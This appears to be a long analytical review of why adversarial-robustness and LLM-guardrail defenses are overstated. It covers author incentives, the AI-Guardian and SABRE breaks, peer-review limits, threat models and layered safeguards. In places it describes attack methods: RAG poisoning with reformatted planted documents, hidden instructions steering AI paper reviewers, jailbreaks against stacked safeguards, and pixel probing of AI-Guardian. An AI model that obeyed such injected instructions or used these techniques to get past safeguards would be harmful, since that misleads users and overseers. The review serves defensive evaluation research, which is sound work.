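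In interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three language-processing researchers said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing models. Researchers in computer systems and privacy reported no such pressure from leaderboards, because their fields judge work by proofs and guarantees. If this holds more widely, researchers should feel less pressure to report a high score for certified defenses than for defenses supported only by test results. The evidence is limited, though, because the interviews included only three language-processing researchers and covered language-model leaderboards, not defenses.

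### Stopping when the result looks good

Conferences choose among the results that authors submit, and authors influence those results by deciding when to stop attacking their own defenses. Suppose a defense is weak and each well-built attack has a 40% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A team that stops after one attack has a 60% chance of missing the weakness, compared with about 8% for a team that runs five. But after one failed attack, the team already has a publishable number, and more attacks can only undermine it. If the first attack succeeds, the team has good reason to change the defense or check whether the result came from a bug. This difference in incentives can bias the results even if every team is honest.

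Unlike selection by conferences, this incentive would remain even if conferences accepted every paper, because authors would still prefer to be known for a defense that works.

*Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) provides some experimental evidence from statistical computing. The researchers evaluated four new methods, each under a study design from another paper, and three did worse. They describe how authors can add or drop test conditions after seeing the results, but do not assume that this happened with the four methods. A design could also suit a method because people who invent a method for a certain kind of data naturally test it on that kind.

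For defenses, the evidence is circumstantial. The ensemble whose developers ran their attack for only ten steps is consistent with this view, as is the paper that denied gradient masking although its own figure showed signs of it. But in both cases, the researchers may not have known better.

The one survey of authors about such errors gives some support to the view that they come from ignorance. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. The researchers then contacted 135 of the papers' authors. All 49 who replied agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one of the mistakes, and most said that the field lacked awareness of them. However, the researchers asked whether the mistakes were common and easy to avoid, not why people made them. Authors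 may also find it easier to admit that they didn't know something than that they had stopped looking for problems. Most of the 30 papers use machine learning for security tasks such as detecting malware, so they are not defense papers in the sense used here.

None of these studies examined records of what teams tried before they published. A log of every attack, in order, would show whether teams tend to stop at the first good result and whether they look harder for bugs after a bad one.

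### Broad claims and narrow tests

Authors also choose the threat model, and an easy one makes any defense look strong. According to Carlini, however, conferences discourage authors from openly assuming a weak attacker. He writes that the only way to get a defense accepted seems to be to claim that it works in all threat models, preferably with very high accuracy. He knows of good papers with narrower claims that are never accepted, and he considers any paper that claims strong results in every threat model wrong.

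Researchers overstate a defense's security when they test it against a narrow attacker but describe the result broadly. If they limit the claim to that attacker and it holds, they haven't overstated anything. But reviewers want both a high number and a wide scope, and a narrow test described broadly offers both. If Carlini's account is right, this practice will be common.

*REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) supports part of this view. It draws on interviews and surveys of 30 researchers in and around machine learning about how they report their work's limitations. More than half mentioned the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected. One said reviewers would use a long list as "fuel" to attack the paper, though leaving out every limitation was risky too. Another, who works on language processing, said that because reviewers value general results, "you want to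 overemphasize your generalizability". Two junior researchers said their advisors had told them they mentioned too many limitations.

These are the most direct statements of motive available, and they closely match Carlini's description. But the researchers recruited most participants through social media, and only one participant listed adversarial attacks as a specialty. That person admitted leaving out limitations, but these were about the work's effects on society, not the strength of a test. The study shows that machine learning researchers feel pressure to claim more than they have demonstrated, but not how often that pressure changes a robustness claim.

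*Dos and Don'ts* found that more than half of its 30 papers used an at least partly inappropriate threat model, usually because they did not consider that someone might attack the learning system itself. The paper could not establish whether any researchers had chosen their threat model for convenience. A useful study of defense papers would take a random sample and compare the attacker described in each abstract with the attacker used in the experiments. It would not require new attacks or knowledge of the researchers' motives.

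### Companies that publish defenses of their own products

A company that sells a guardrail has a further reason to report a low attack success rate, because it can use the number in its advertising. This incentive may be strongest for start-ups. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote in 2018 that investors sometimes funded a company on the basis of a single paper, and that, in Lipton's experience, press coverage of the research attracted those investors. They could not tell whether careless papers attracted investment or investment encouraged careless papers.

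Companies also have reasons to want accurate tests, because their products face real attackers and a customer who suffers a break-in may leave. But a company can act on an accurate test without publishing it. Zhang notes that companies have little incentive to describe their protections in detail, so the public literature may contain little about the defenses they use. A stronger objection is that many companies don't care enough about security. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) describes security as often a secondary consideration for organizations that deploy machine learning.

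The three guardrails that did worst when Nasr and colleagues re-tested them all came from companies: Protect AI, Meta and Google. This doesn't show that commercial motives made the claims worse, because defenses of every type failed in that study. Testing for an effect of commercial motives would require comparing how much company papers and university papers overstate security, for similar defenses under the same attacks. Six of the study's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and still reported that a Google product failed, which is some evidence against a simple commercial explanation.

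### Authors who publish their own failures

Some teams report breaking their own defenses, so doing this doesn't always prevent publication. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for systems that look up documents before answering a question. An attacker can plant false documents in the collection so that the system repeats them. The defense screens documents as they arrive, ranks them by trust when a question comes in, and has three language models from different companies vote on the answer. It cut the success rate of a published attack from 79% to 1%.

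Mohanty and colleagues then attacked the defense themselves. They changed only the formatting of the planted documents, leaving out a copy of the question and adding a plausible title. All 500 documents they tested got past the first screen, and the other two layers did not compensate. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defense and 56% without it. The three models often agreed on the wrong answer because they had all read the same planted text. One passage of the paper still describes an adaptive test as future work, which suggests the team ran the test late, when they already had a 1% result they could have published.

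Other teams have reported partial failures of their own defenses. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) studies hidden instructions in scientific papers that tell an AI reviewer to give a high score. It proposes a defense and then shows that an adaptive attack gets around it, raising the average score from 7.06 to 8.11. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) separates the proven part of its defense from the unproven part. None of its adaptive attackers got the system to authorize an action, which the proof rules out. They did sometimes change the task or the format of an answer, for example by turning the answer into a haiku, and the paper reports that the unproven part gets somewhat weaker under such attacks.

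These cases show that the incentive is not overwhelming, but each team had something else to offer. *Give a Positive Review Only* also presents the attacks, *Composable Trust for Language Models* has its proof, and Mohanty and colleagues list "negative results" among their paper's keywords and present the failure as a finding about layered defenses in general. A team whose only contribution is a defense that failed would have a harder time publishing. The fact that a paper is public also doesn't show that a leading conference would accept it.

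The incentive to test weakly also depends on timing. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the main contributors to the study by Nasr and colleagues, had earlier helped create StruQ, a defense that trains a model to ignore injected instructions. The study's attack beat StruQ in every case the team tried. Sitawarin's willingness to help break his own work suggests that authors don't always protect their defenses. But StruQ was already public by then, so he gained another paper without losing the first.

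## The view that peer review fails to catch and correct wrong claims

Some researchers argue that wrong claims last because reviewers lack the time or skill to find the errors before publication, and conferences have almost no way to amend a paper after accepting it. For example, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a top computer security conference, accepted two image defense papers, one in 2023 and one in 2024, that reported results no defense could achieve.

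### AI-Guardian, 2023

AI-Guardian protects a classifier with a secret. A server covers certain pixels of each incoming image with a fixed pattern. The classifier has learned to mislabel images with that pattern according to a secret scheme, for example by calling every 3 a 7, and the server translates the label back. The paper argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to learn the secret.

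To find which pixels the server covered, Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, sent it an all-black image and then 784 others, each with a different pixel lit. If lighting a pixel left the output unchanged, the server was covering that pixel. To find the label scheme, he needed only the public classifier. Its training had made it unusually easy to push an image from its true label to the secret substitute, so he tried every pair of labels and picked the easiest. He then searched for a pattern that reproduced the server's outputs. All three steps worked on each of 100 test models.

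An attack aimed at a chosen wrong label succeeded 92% of the time on the authors' released models, leaving 8% robustness instead of the 98% they had claimed. The authors acknowledged that the attack worked. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under Carlini's direction.

A reader could have suspected the result from the paper's own figures. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with a cap of 1.0 on changes to each pixel can replace any image with any other, so attacks should always succeed unless the classifier gives every image the same label. The authors reported that attacks succeeded at most about 30% of the time with a cap of 2.0, twice the scale. (Carlini's later blog post puts the cap at 2.5.) They reported less than 15% success for an attacker who could replace the central 90% of the image, which contains nearly all of a handwritten digit. One attack succeeded 20% of the time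 with a cap of 0.75 but less than 10% with a cap of 1.0, although an attacker with the larger cap can always make the smaller change.

### SABRE, 2024, and the gray square

The next year, S&P accepted a paper describing SABRE, which filters noise out of an image before classifying it. In his blog post, Carlini reads one of the paper's figures as showing more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits with a cap of 0.5, and in his paper on the attack he gives 92.66% for the same cap. Both numbers are impossible, and the proof doesn't depend on how SABRE works.

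Every pixel has a brightness $x_j$ between 0 and 1, so it is never more than 0.5 away from the middle of the scale:

$$|x_j - 0.5| \le 0.5$$

An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can therefore turn every picture into the same solid gray square, $g$. The classifier has to give that square some label, $c$. It will give the same label whichever digit the picture used to show, so it is right only when the correct label happens to be $c$. If the ten digits are equally common,

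$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(g)=y_i\big] \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[c=y_i\big] \;=\; \frac{1}{10}$$

The inequality holds because the gray square is one of the allowed alterations, and the worst allowed alteration lowers accuracy at least as much. The limit also applies to a classifier that guesses. If it gives the gray square label $k$ with probability $p_k$, its expected accuracy is $\sum_k p_k \cdot \tfrac{1}{10}$, which is again one tenth. (In the standard test set the most common digit makes up about 11% of the images, so the exact limit is slightly higher.) A reported accuracy of 60% therefore means that the attack failed to find an adversarial example for about half of the images.

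SABRE also reported 83.57% accuracy on recordings of spoken commands with no attack, and 95.40% under a standard attack. An attacker can leave a recording unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack can't be higher than accuracy with no attack.

### Four releases and four breaks

The cause was a bug in the test code. The authors had used BPDA, which, as described earlier, substitutes an approximate gradient for a step with no usable one. SABRE's filter already had a usable gradient, so the substitution discarded useful information. When Carlini removed the substitution, accuracy on digits fell below 5%, and more attack steps brought it to zero. The authors accepted this and released new code, and the same thing happened three more times.

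| Release | What the authors changed | Why the standard attack failed | Carlini's change to the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (original code) | BPDA replaced a good gradient with a poor one | Removed BPDA | 0% accuracy |
| 2 | Added rounding of pixel values, with a smoothed gradient | A bug made the gradient point away from adversarial examples | Added BPDA around the rounding | 100% attack success on photographs, 21% on digits |
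| 3 | Changed about 300 lines, including a new kind of rounding | The gradient was zero everywhere | Ignored the rounding during the search | 0% accuracy on photographs |
| 4 | Removed all rounding | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy on photographs |

The second release of SABRE turned every pixel of a digit fully black or fully white, a trick from 2017 that holds attack success to 13% when used alone. Attacks on SABRE succeeded on 21% of digits, which is worse than the trick alone, so the result is not a partial success for the defense.

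The published paper did not mention rounding. The authors told Carlini that they had left it out because it wasn't an important detail. They also told him, more than once, that it was a necessary part of the defense and was missing from the first release by mistake. After the fourth release, they said they had used the code without rounding for the paper. Carlini points out that these accounts contradict each other. The fourth release does not reproduce the paper's results either, since the standard attack left accuracy on photographs at 100% and the paper had reported 93%.

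Carlini sent the authors an early version of his criticisms and printed their reply in full. In it, they explained that they had misunderstood "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed against SABRE for future work. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to the filter, which acts more strongly on noisier inputs. Carlini answers that leaving the input unchanged would then be a stronger attack than any they tried. They called his argument about the gray square "theoretically sound" but added that it "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". That is true, but it means their figure measured how badly certain attacks performed, not how robust SABRE was.

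After the second break, the authors said another fix was coming. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks for the details, then asked the conference's program chairs for help. He still received nothing he could test, so he published the blog post about two weeks before the conference.

### How much reviewing there is to do

Reviewers may be too overworked to check defense papers properly. Suppose a conference receives 100 of them, the top of Carlini's 2020 estimate of 50 to 100, and wants three reviews of each. If each reviewer takes five papers, the conference needs 60 people who can judge whether an attack was strong enough. If it can find only 20, each paper gets one such reviewer on average, and the other two reviewers can outvote that person.

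Reviewers can't repeat the attacks. At three weeks per defense, roughly the pace of the 2020 re-evaluation, one person would need almost six years to test 100 defenses. Checking the same 100 papers for impossible numbers would take 100 hours, at an hour per paper. That check would have caught the errors in AI-Guardian, SABRE and the earlier ensemble whose figure showed nearly 40% accuracy at a cap of 0.5, but not those in the adversarially trained detectors, whose authors had made a subtle mistake in the attack's objective. Better reviewing could therefore remove the most embarrassing errors and still leave much of the overstatement.

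The reviewing load has grown since 2020. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, report more than 27,000 submissions to NeurIPS 2025, a tenfold increase in less than a decade. ICML 2026 had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. At three reviews per paper, each reviewer would handle more than four papers. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000 and shared a post by Denny Zhou saying that the conference had received more submissions than in all its earlier years combined. At ICML's ratio of papers to reviewers, 60,000 submissions would require more than 40,000 reviewers.

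These totals cover all of machine learning, so they don't show how many are defense papers. Conferences can keep up with the overall growth by making authors review each other's papers, but that does not produce more people who have broken a defense. Schaeffer and colleagues think the supply of qualified reviewers has fallen far behind, but Carlini wrote in 2024 that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could have broken these defenses. If he is right, the difficulty is getting the papers to those people.

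Language models could do some of the checking. Carlini gave GPT-4 a screenshot from the SABRE paper and a published list of common mistakes, and it correctly explained why the accuracy at 0.5 was impossible. He had told it which figure to look at, though, so this was easier than reviewing a whole paper. The SABRE team objected that generative models make factual errors and should not judge research.

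The SABRE bug was in the code, which reviewers seldom have time to read. For *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built an AI system that compares a paper's claims with its code, and ran it on 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers. It found code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, 388 of medium or high severity. Eleven researchers checked 120 such findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect.

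Conferences have been slower to give such help to reviewers than to authors. For ICLR 2027, authors could run their drafts through a Google tool that looks for technical and experimental errors, but ICLR (2026) promised that reviewers would not see the results. An author could ignore a warning without anyone knowing. At ICML 2026, organizers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited use. Dudík reports that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. But 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, which weakens the comparison. Scores also don't directly measure how many errors reviewers caught.

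### Whether expert reviewers would be enough

A lack of security expertise at machine learning conferences does not fully explain why reviewers missed these errors. S&P's reviewers are security researchers, whose field routinely assumes an attacker who knows the design, yet S&P accepted both papers four and five years after Carlini and his colleagues published the gray-square argument as advice on testing. Sending defense papers to security conferences is therefore not a complete remedy.

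Security is a broad field, and outsiders don't know who reviewed the two papers. The reviewers may have been specialists in networks or malware who had never seen the gray-square argument. Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for AI-Guardian, because nobody needs special training to see that a brightness between 0 and 1 can't change by 2. Reviewers more likely missed that error through haste. Carlini suggests another reason, that reviewers find near-perfect accuracy more tempting than a marginal improvement.

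Two papers also do not show how often expert reviewers fail. Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because it was "obviously insecure". S&P's reviewers may have rejected many similar papers, but the conference keeps rejected submissions confidential.

Security reviewers have also rejected good attack research. Carlini (2022) recalls in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* that the European edition of S&P rejected the original paper, which argued for testing defenses with gradient-based attacks. One reviewer wrote a single sentence saying, in effect, that it was not a security paper. Others found "no real insights". By 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. The subject was new then, so reviewers may now judge such work better.

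### After a defense is broken

A journal can attach a correction to a paper or retract it. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the largest machine learning conferences generally have no editors who can remove a paper, no process for adding errata, and no way to make authors withdraw their work. Authors rarely withdraw a paper voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake. ICLR allows public comments on its papers, but few people see the comments and no independent expert checks them.

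Authors sometimes leave errors in place for reasons other than embarrassment. Carlini's most cited paper contains two wrong equations, which he has not corrected because he regards a paper as a record of what its authors did at the time. Those errors are trivial, and he would make an exception for something as serious as a retraction. But if most researchers think this way, a reader who downloads a broken defense paper will usually find the original claim with no warning.

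Other researchers then keep using the broken work. Tramèr and colleagues broke ME-Net two months after its publication in December 2019, but SABRE still used it as a point of comparison in 2024. The SABRE team told Carlini that they knew about the break, but their paper didn't mention it. They defended the comparison by saying that ME-Net resembles SABRE and scores well under its original test. That test had already failed to expose ME-Net's weakness, so a good score on it was poor evidence for SABRE.

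Prizes make this problem worse. In 2022, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to a paper claiming that a method for shrinking datasets also protects the privacy of the people in them. Schaeffer and colleagues recount how Carlini and two co-authors showed that the method was no more private than a naive alternative, and that the supporting proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which has 2% as many citations as the paper it critiques. This is a rough measure, since few papers are cited as often as a famous one, but it suggests that many people read the claim without the critique.

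Critics often end up posting on blogs and social media, where nobody checks their work either. Authors can dismiss such criticism until people lose interest, and careless critics can damage sound research. Critics also get little reward for their effort. Carlini has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next image defense that appears at a top security conference before he publishes his own attack on it.

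### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues consider it impractical to fix pre-publication review, because volunteer reviewers have only a few weeks and little reason to do more than they must. They propose that conferences add a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Critics could take as long as they needed to examine a published paper, and reviewers would judge whether the critique was correct, substantive, constructive and important. The criticized paper's authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the original. The proposal appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025, where the panel *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* discussed it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their case rests on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little research on what happens to critiques.

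One objection to a new track for critiques is that important refutations already get published. This is largely true for defenses, since the large re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020 appeared at ICML and NeurIPS. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critiques are harder to publish than ordinary papers, because reviewers may not care about the criticized work or may have ties to its authors. A new track would probably help most with papers that break a single defense. Carlini calls his one-line attack on SABRE "entirely uninteresting", and a reviewer looking for new ideas would have to agree, although the attack refuted a paper at a leading conference. But the new track's reviewers might also reject it, because critiques would have to concern influential work.

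Critics of the track also worry that it would attract petty or hostile submissions, and that the refutations could themselves be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues answer the first worry with the review criteria and a right of reply. They acknowledge that the second problem has already occurred with a refutation of the multi-resolution image defense. One of the defense's developers found the bug in that refutation, which is a good argument for involving the original authors in the review.

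NeurIPS has since adopted a narrower measure. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018, would be an official track of NeurIPS 2026, its first dedicated place at a major conference. NeurIPS welcomes failed replications as much as successful ones. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept a study, which its authors then present only at the Sydney meeting. The study does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. NeurIPS (2026) also added a category for negative results to its main track, with a high bar for significance and originality.

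The reproducibility track accepted 16 papers, which their authors are due to present on December 10, 2026. Iversen and colleagues won the best paper award. The list from MLRC (2026) also includes a critique that Schaeffer and colleagues wrote as an example of what their own track would publish. It attacks a prominent ICLR 2025 paper about how language models choose words. The critique won an outstanding paper award, so at least one blunt refutation has received official recognition. Judging by the titles, only one of the 16 papers re-tests a defense, a method for protecting photographs of faces from AI editing. In two cases, two of the papers re-test the same work.

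The track could not have helped with AI-Guardian or SABRE, because it covers only papers published since 2025 at machine learning conferences and journals. Both papers appeared earlier, at a venue it doesn't cover. The track is also very small compared with the number of disputes that AI can now generate. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers accepted at ICML 2026. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. For 242 papers, separate teams reached conflicting results, so a conference correcting its record would first have to decide which team was right.

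## The view that defenses are judged too harshly

Some researchers accept that critics keep breaking defenses but think the critics ask too much. Youqian Zhang argued in May 2026 that the field holds attacks and defenses to different standards. In Zhang's view, an attack paper only has to show one model failing under conditions that suit the attacker, while a defense has to protect many models on many datasets against attackers who adapt to it, and still leave the system fast and useful.

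Part of this difference follows from logic. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, an attack has to show that one allowed alteration fools the model, and a defense has to rule out all of them:

$$\text{attack: } \exists\,\delta\in\Delta,\ f(x+\delta)\neq y \qquad\qquad \text{defense: } \forall\,\delta\in\Delta,\ f(x+\delta)=y$$

Each statement negates the other, so no reform of reviewing could make them equally easy to prove. The other demands are choices, and reviewers could accept a defense that works for one kind of model, just as they accept an attack that works on one. Zhang's example comes from federated learning, in which participants train a model together by sharing updates instead of data. Attacks that reconstruct someone's data from an update often work best when the update comes from a single training example, while defenses have to work in more realistic conditions.

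### Counting attack and defense papers

To measure the imbalance, Zhang collected 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers (SoKs), a type of survey common at security conferences, and labeled the works they cite. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. The ratio averaged 2.15 in 15 other surveys for which Zhang could calculate it.

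The imbalance is greatest at security venues, with 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers, a ratio of 2.10. AI venues are close to even, at 1.12. NeurIPS (0.82) and ICML (0.84) have more defense papers than attack papers.

Zhang acknowledges that these counts reflect how surveys present the field, not everything it produces. They also depend heavily on which surveys are in the sample. One survey of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defense papers, while one of certified defenses cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. With duplicates included, Zhang's table gives 1.40 attack papers per defense paper. Leaving out the black-box survey lowers that to 1.10, and leaving out the certified-defense survey instead raises it to 1.92. The labels are debatable too. Zhang counts tools that hide faces from recognition systems as attacks, though someone who uses one to avoid surveillance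 would call it a defense.

Even a complete count would not show that anyone judges defenses unfairly. Defense papers could be scarce because reviewers are strict, but also because working defenses are hard to build or companies keep theirs private. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had all appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, so reviewers there can hardly have been too strict with them. In Zhang's data, each of those conferences has more defense papers than attack papers.

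### Attack papers overclaim too

Zhang has better evidence for a related complaint, that attack papers get away with weak evaluations. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and re-tested some of them. One paper had claimed that its new attack beat an older one, but it gave the new attack four practice models and the older attack none. Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same four models, so that it first tried adversarial examples built on them, then ran as usual on the remaining images.

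| Attack | Practice models | Success rate | Average queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack, as originally compared | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| New attack | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Older attack, adapted | Four | 100% | 117 |

Attack papers also favor easy targets. Against ordinary models with a generous cap on pixel changes, nearly every attack succeeds almost every time, so it is hard to tell which attack is best. When Suya and colleagues halved the cap, some attacks succeeded less than 60% of the time.

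But they also found that some attacks had been underestimated. One succeeded less than 20% of the time at the customary stopping point, but nearly 80% of the time when it ran longer. A team that tested its defense against this attack with the customary settings would have overestimated its security, so careless attack papers can also make defenses look good.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, found a more serious problem in membership inference attacks on language models. Researchers rarely know exactly which texts a model was trained on, so many used older texts as likely training data and texts from after the model's cutoff date for comparison. These attacks are usually scored by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. One well-known attack scored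 0.74 on a set of Wikipedia excerpts.

Meeus and colleagues built a classifier that only counts words, without using the language model. It scored 0.99 on the same kind of excerpts, mainly by relying on years such as 2014 and 2023, so the attack's score isn't evidence that the model had memorized anything. At least ten new attacks relied on data collected in this way. When Meeus and colleagues used texts that a model's developers had randomly assigned to training or testing, the original attacks and five newer ones did about as well as chance. Their own earlier attack, which had scored 0.86 on books, was affected too.

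People who propose attacks evidently overclaim for some of the same reasons as people who propose defenses. This does little to defend the broken defenses, though, because a paper that exaggerates its attack's efficiency has still produced images that fool the model, and anyone can check them. Membership inference is harder to check, because a correct answer may come from luck or from clues about the text's date. Meeus and colleagues note that researchers have also used the flawed datasets to test privacy protections and machine unlearning. A sound defense could look leaky in such a test, because the attack could still tell old text from new even if the model no longer memorized anything.

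### Attackers in the laboratory and outside it

Another objection is that the tests assume the wrong attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that most defense papers had studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any particular security problem. In the usual game, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original and did not find one. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for example, can crop the picture or add a border to get past a copyright detector, because their viewers don't mind.

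Many papers used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it would be easier to knock the sign over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary images. If a defense raises the error rate from 5% to 13%, the attacker needs about eight images on average instead of 20.

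Whether such a defense is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the accuracy on ordinary inputs without and with the defense, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ the accuracy under attack. If a share $q$ of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the defense improves overall accuracy when

$$q > \frac{a_0-a_1}{(a_0-a_1)+(r_1-r_0)}$$

If a defense lowers ordinary accuracy from 95% to 87% and raises accuracy under attack from zero to 50%, it improves overall accuracy only when more than 14% of inputs are attacks. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison in which the threshold for one defense was 7.1%. The calculation supports their point that the harm from making a model robust can outweigh the benefit, but it also shows why overstatement matters in practice. If a re-test found that accuracy under attack was only 10%, the threshold in the example would rise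 from 14% to 44%, and a company that had trusted the paper might have made its product worse.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company also gave them data from its phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in one month. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion tricks that had been around for decades.

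Later work supports parts of this. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners and found that every type of attack in the survey was relevant to somebody, but that researchers often assume attackers have information they would rarely get. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network intrusion detection systems, where outsiders can't see the model's gradients and most defenses against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) advises against adopting a robust model where an attack is unlikely.

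The evidence about real attackers has a gap, because a successful evasion may never reach an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this in their conference slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Attackers may also find the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that they could search by trial and error instead. And some attackers have strong motives. *AdVersarial* (2018) studied ad blockers that recognize advertisements by their appearance. Publishers and advertising networks want to get past these blockers, and retraining a blocker takes far more resources than producing a new attack.

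The objection is weakest for language models, because anyone can type a jailbreak. The human participants recruited by Nasr and colleagues did not need to compute gradients, so a defense that fails against them has failed against a realistic kind of attacker.

Some critics of defenses also want research to be more realistic. In his slides *2021 attacks that matter* (2021), Carlini urged researchers to work on real systems and wrote, "I don't care if a defense is robust." He wanted the research to teach people something new.

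### Defenses that raise the attacker's costs

An imperfect defense may still be useful if it makes attacks more expensive. Apruzzese and colleagues say that a defense should "raise the bar", since real attackers choose the cheapest way to reach their goal and give up if it costs too much. Suppose each attempt costs one cent and a defense lowers the success rate from 50% to 5%. The average cost of a success rises from two cents to 20 cents. That could ruin a spammer who earns ten cents per success, but it would not deter a thief who expects to empty a bank account.

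A paper that defends its method on these grounds should therefore state the cost, but few do. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from leading security conferences and found only three that gave a cost in money. None counted human effort. Most attack papers counted queries to the model, which can be misleading. In one contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last. The third-placed team used 608 but submitted first, so an attacker short of time might prefer its approach.

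*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) estimates the cost of an attack by assigning a cost to each change a phisher could make to a website and calculating the cheapest set of changes that evades the detector. Raising costs helped only when it eliminated the cheap ways to evade detection. For example, if three ways cost 2, 5 and 9 units, doubling the cost of the two expensive ones doesn't help, because the attacker can still use the one that costs 2.

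A claim that every successful attack requires at least a certain amount of effort or distortion is therefore also a claim about the worst case, because one successful attack that requires less refutes it. Authors who make this claim still need to test it with adaptive attacks, measuring what the attacks require instead of how often they succeed. Some defenses in the record would do badly on that measure too, such as the detector of adversarial speech recordings, which barely raised the distortion an attacker needed.

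### Defenses in layers

A weak defense might also be useful alongside others. Facebook's spam filter, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attackers who send large numbers of queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning models at the end. The system also delays its verdict, so a spammer can't easily learn from each attempt. A laboratory attack on one of the deep-learning models would be weak evidence about the whole system's security.

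How much a layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the others. If two layers let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets through both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two defense layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, 5.5% if their failures had a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if they always failed together.

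*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested this in 2026 with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small language model from 2023. With no safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. A guardrail model alone cut this to 3%, leaving little for the others to add, so the researchers also tested the other six without it. Five of the six did not measurably reduce attack success on their own, and the best one reduced it to 65%.

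| Six safeguards without the guardrail model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| All six, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| All six, attacked together | 57% |

The prediction counts a request as a failure only if every safeguard failed on it when attacked separately. Stacking the safeguards helped, but less than half as much as predicted. In four pairs, the combination was no better than the stronger safeguard alone.

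The six safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but this may not be because their designs are similar. Some harmful requests are easier than others to get past any safeguard. The results of two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of about 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher one. The average correlation among the six safeguards fell by 71% after accounting for how easy each request was.

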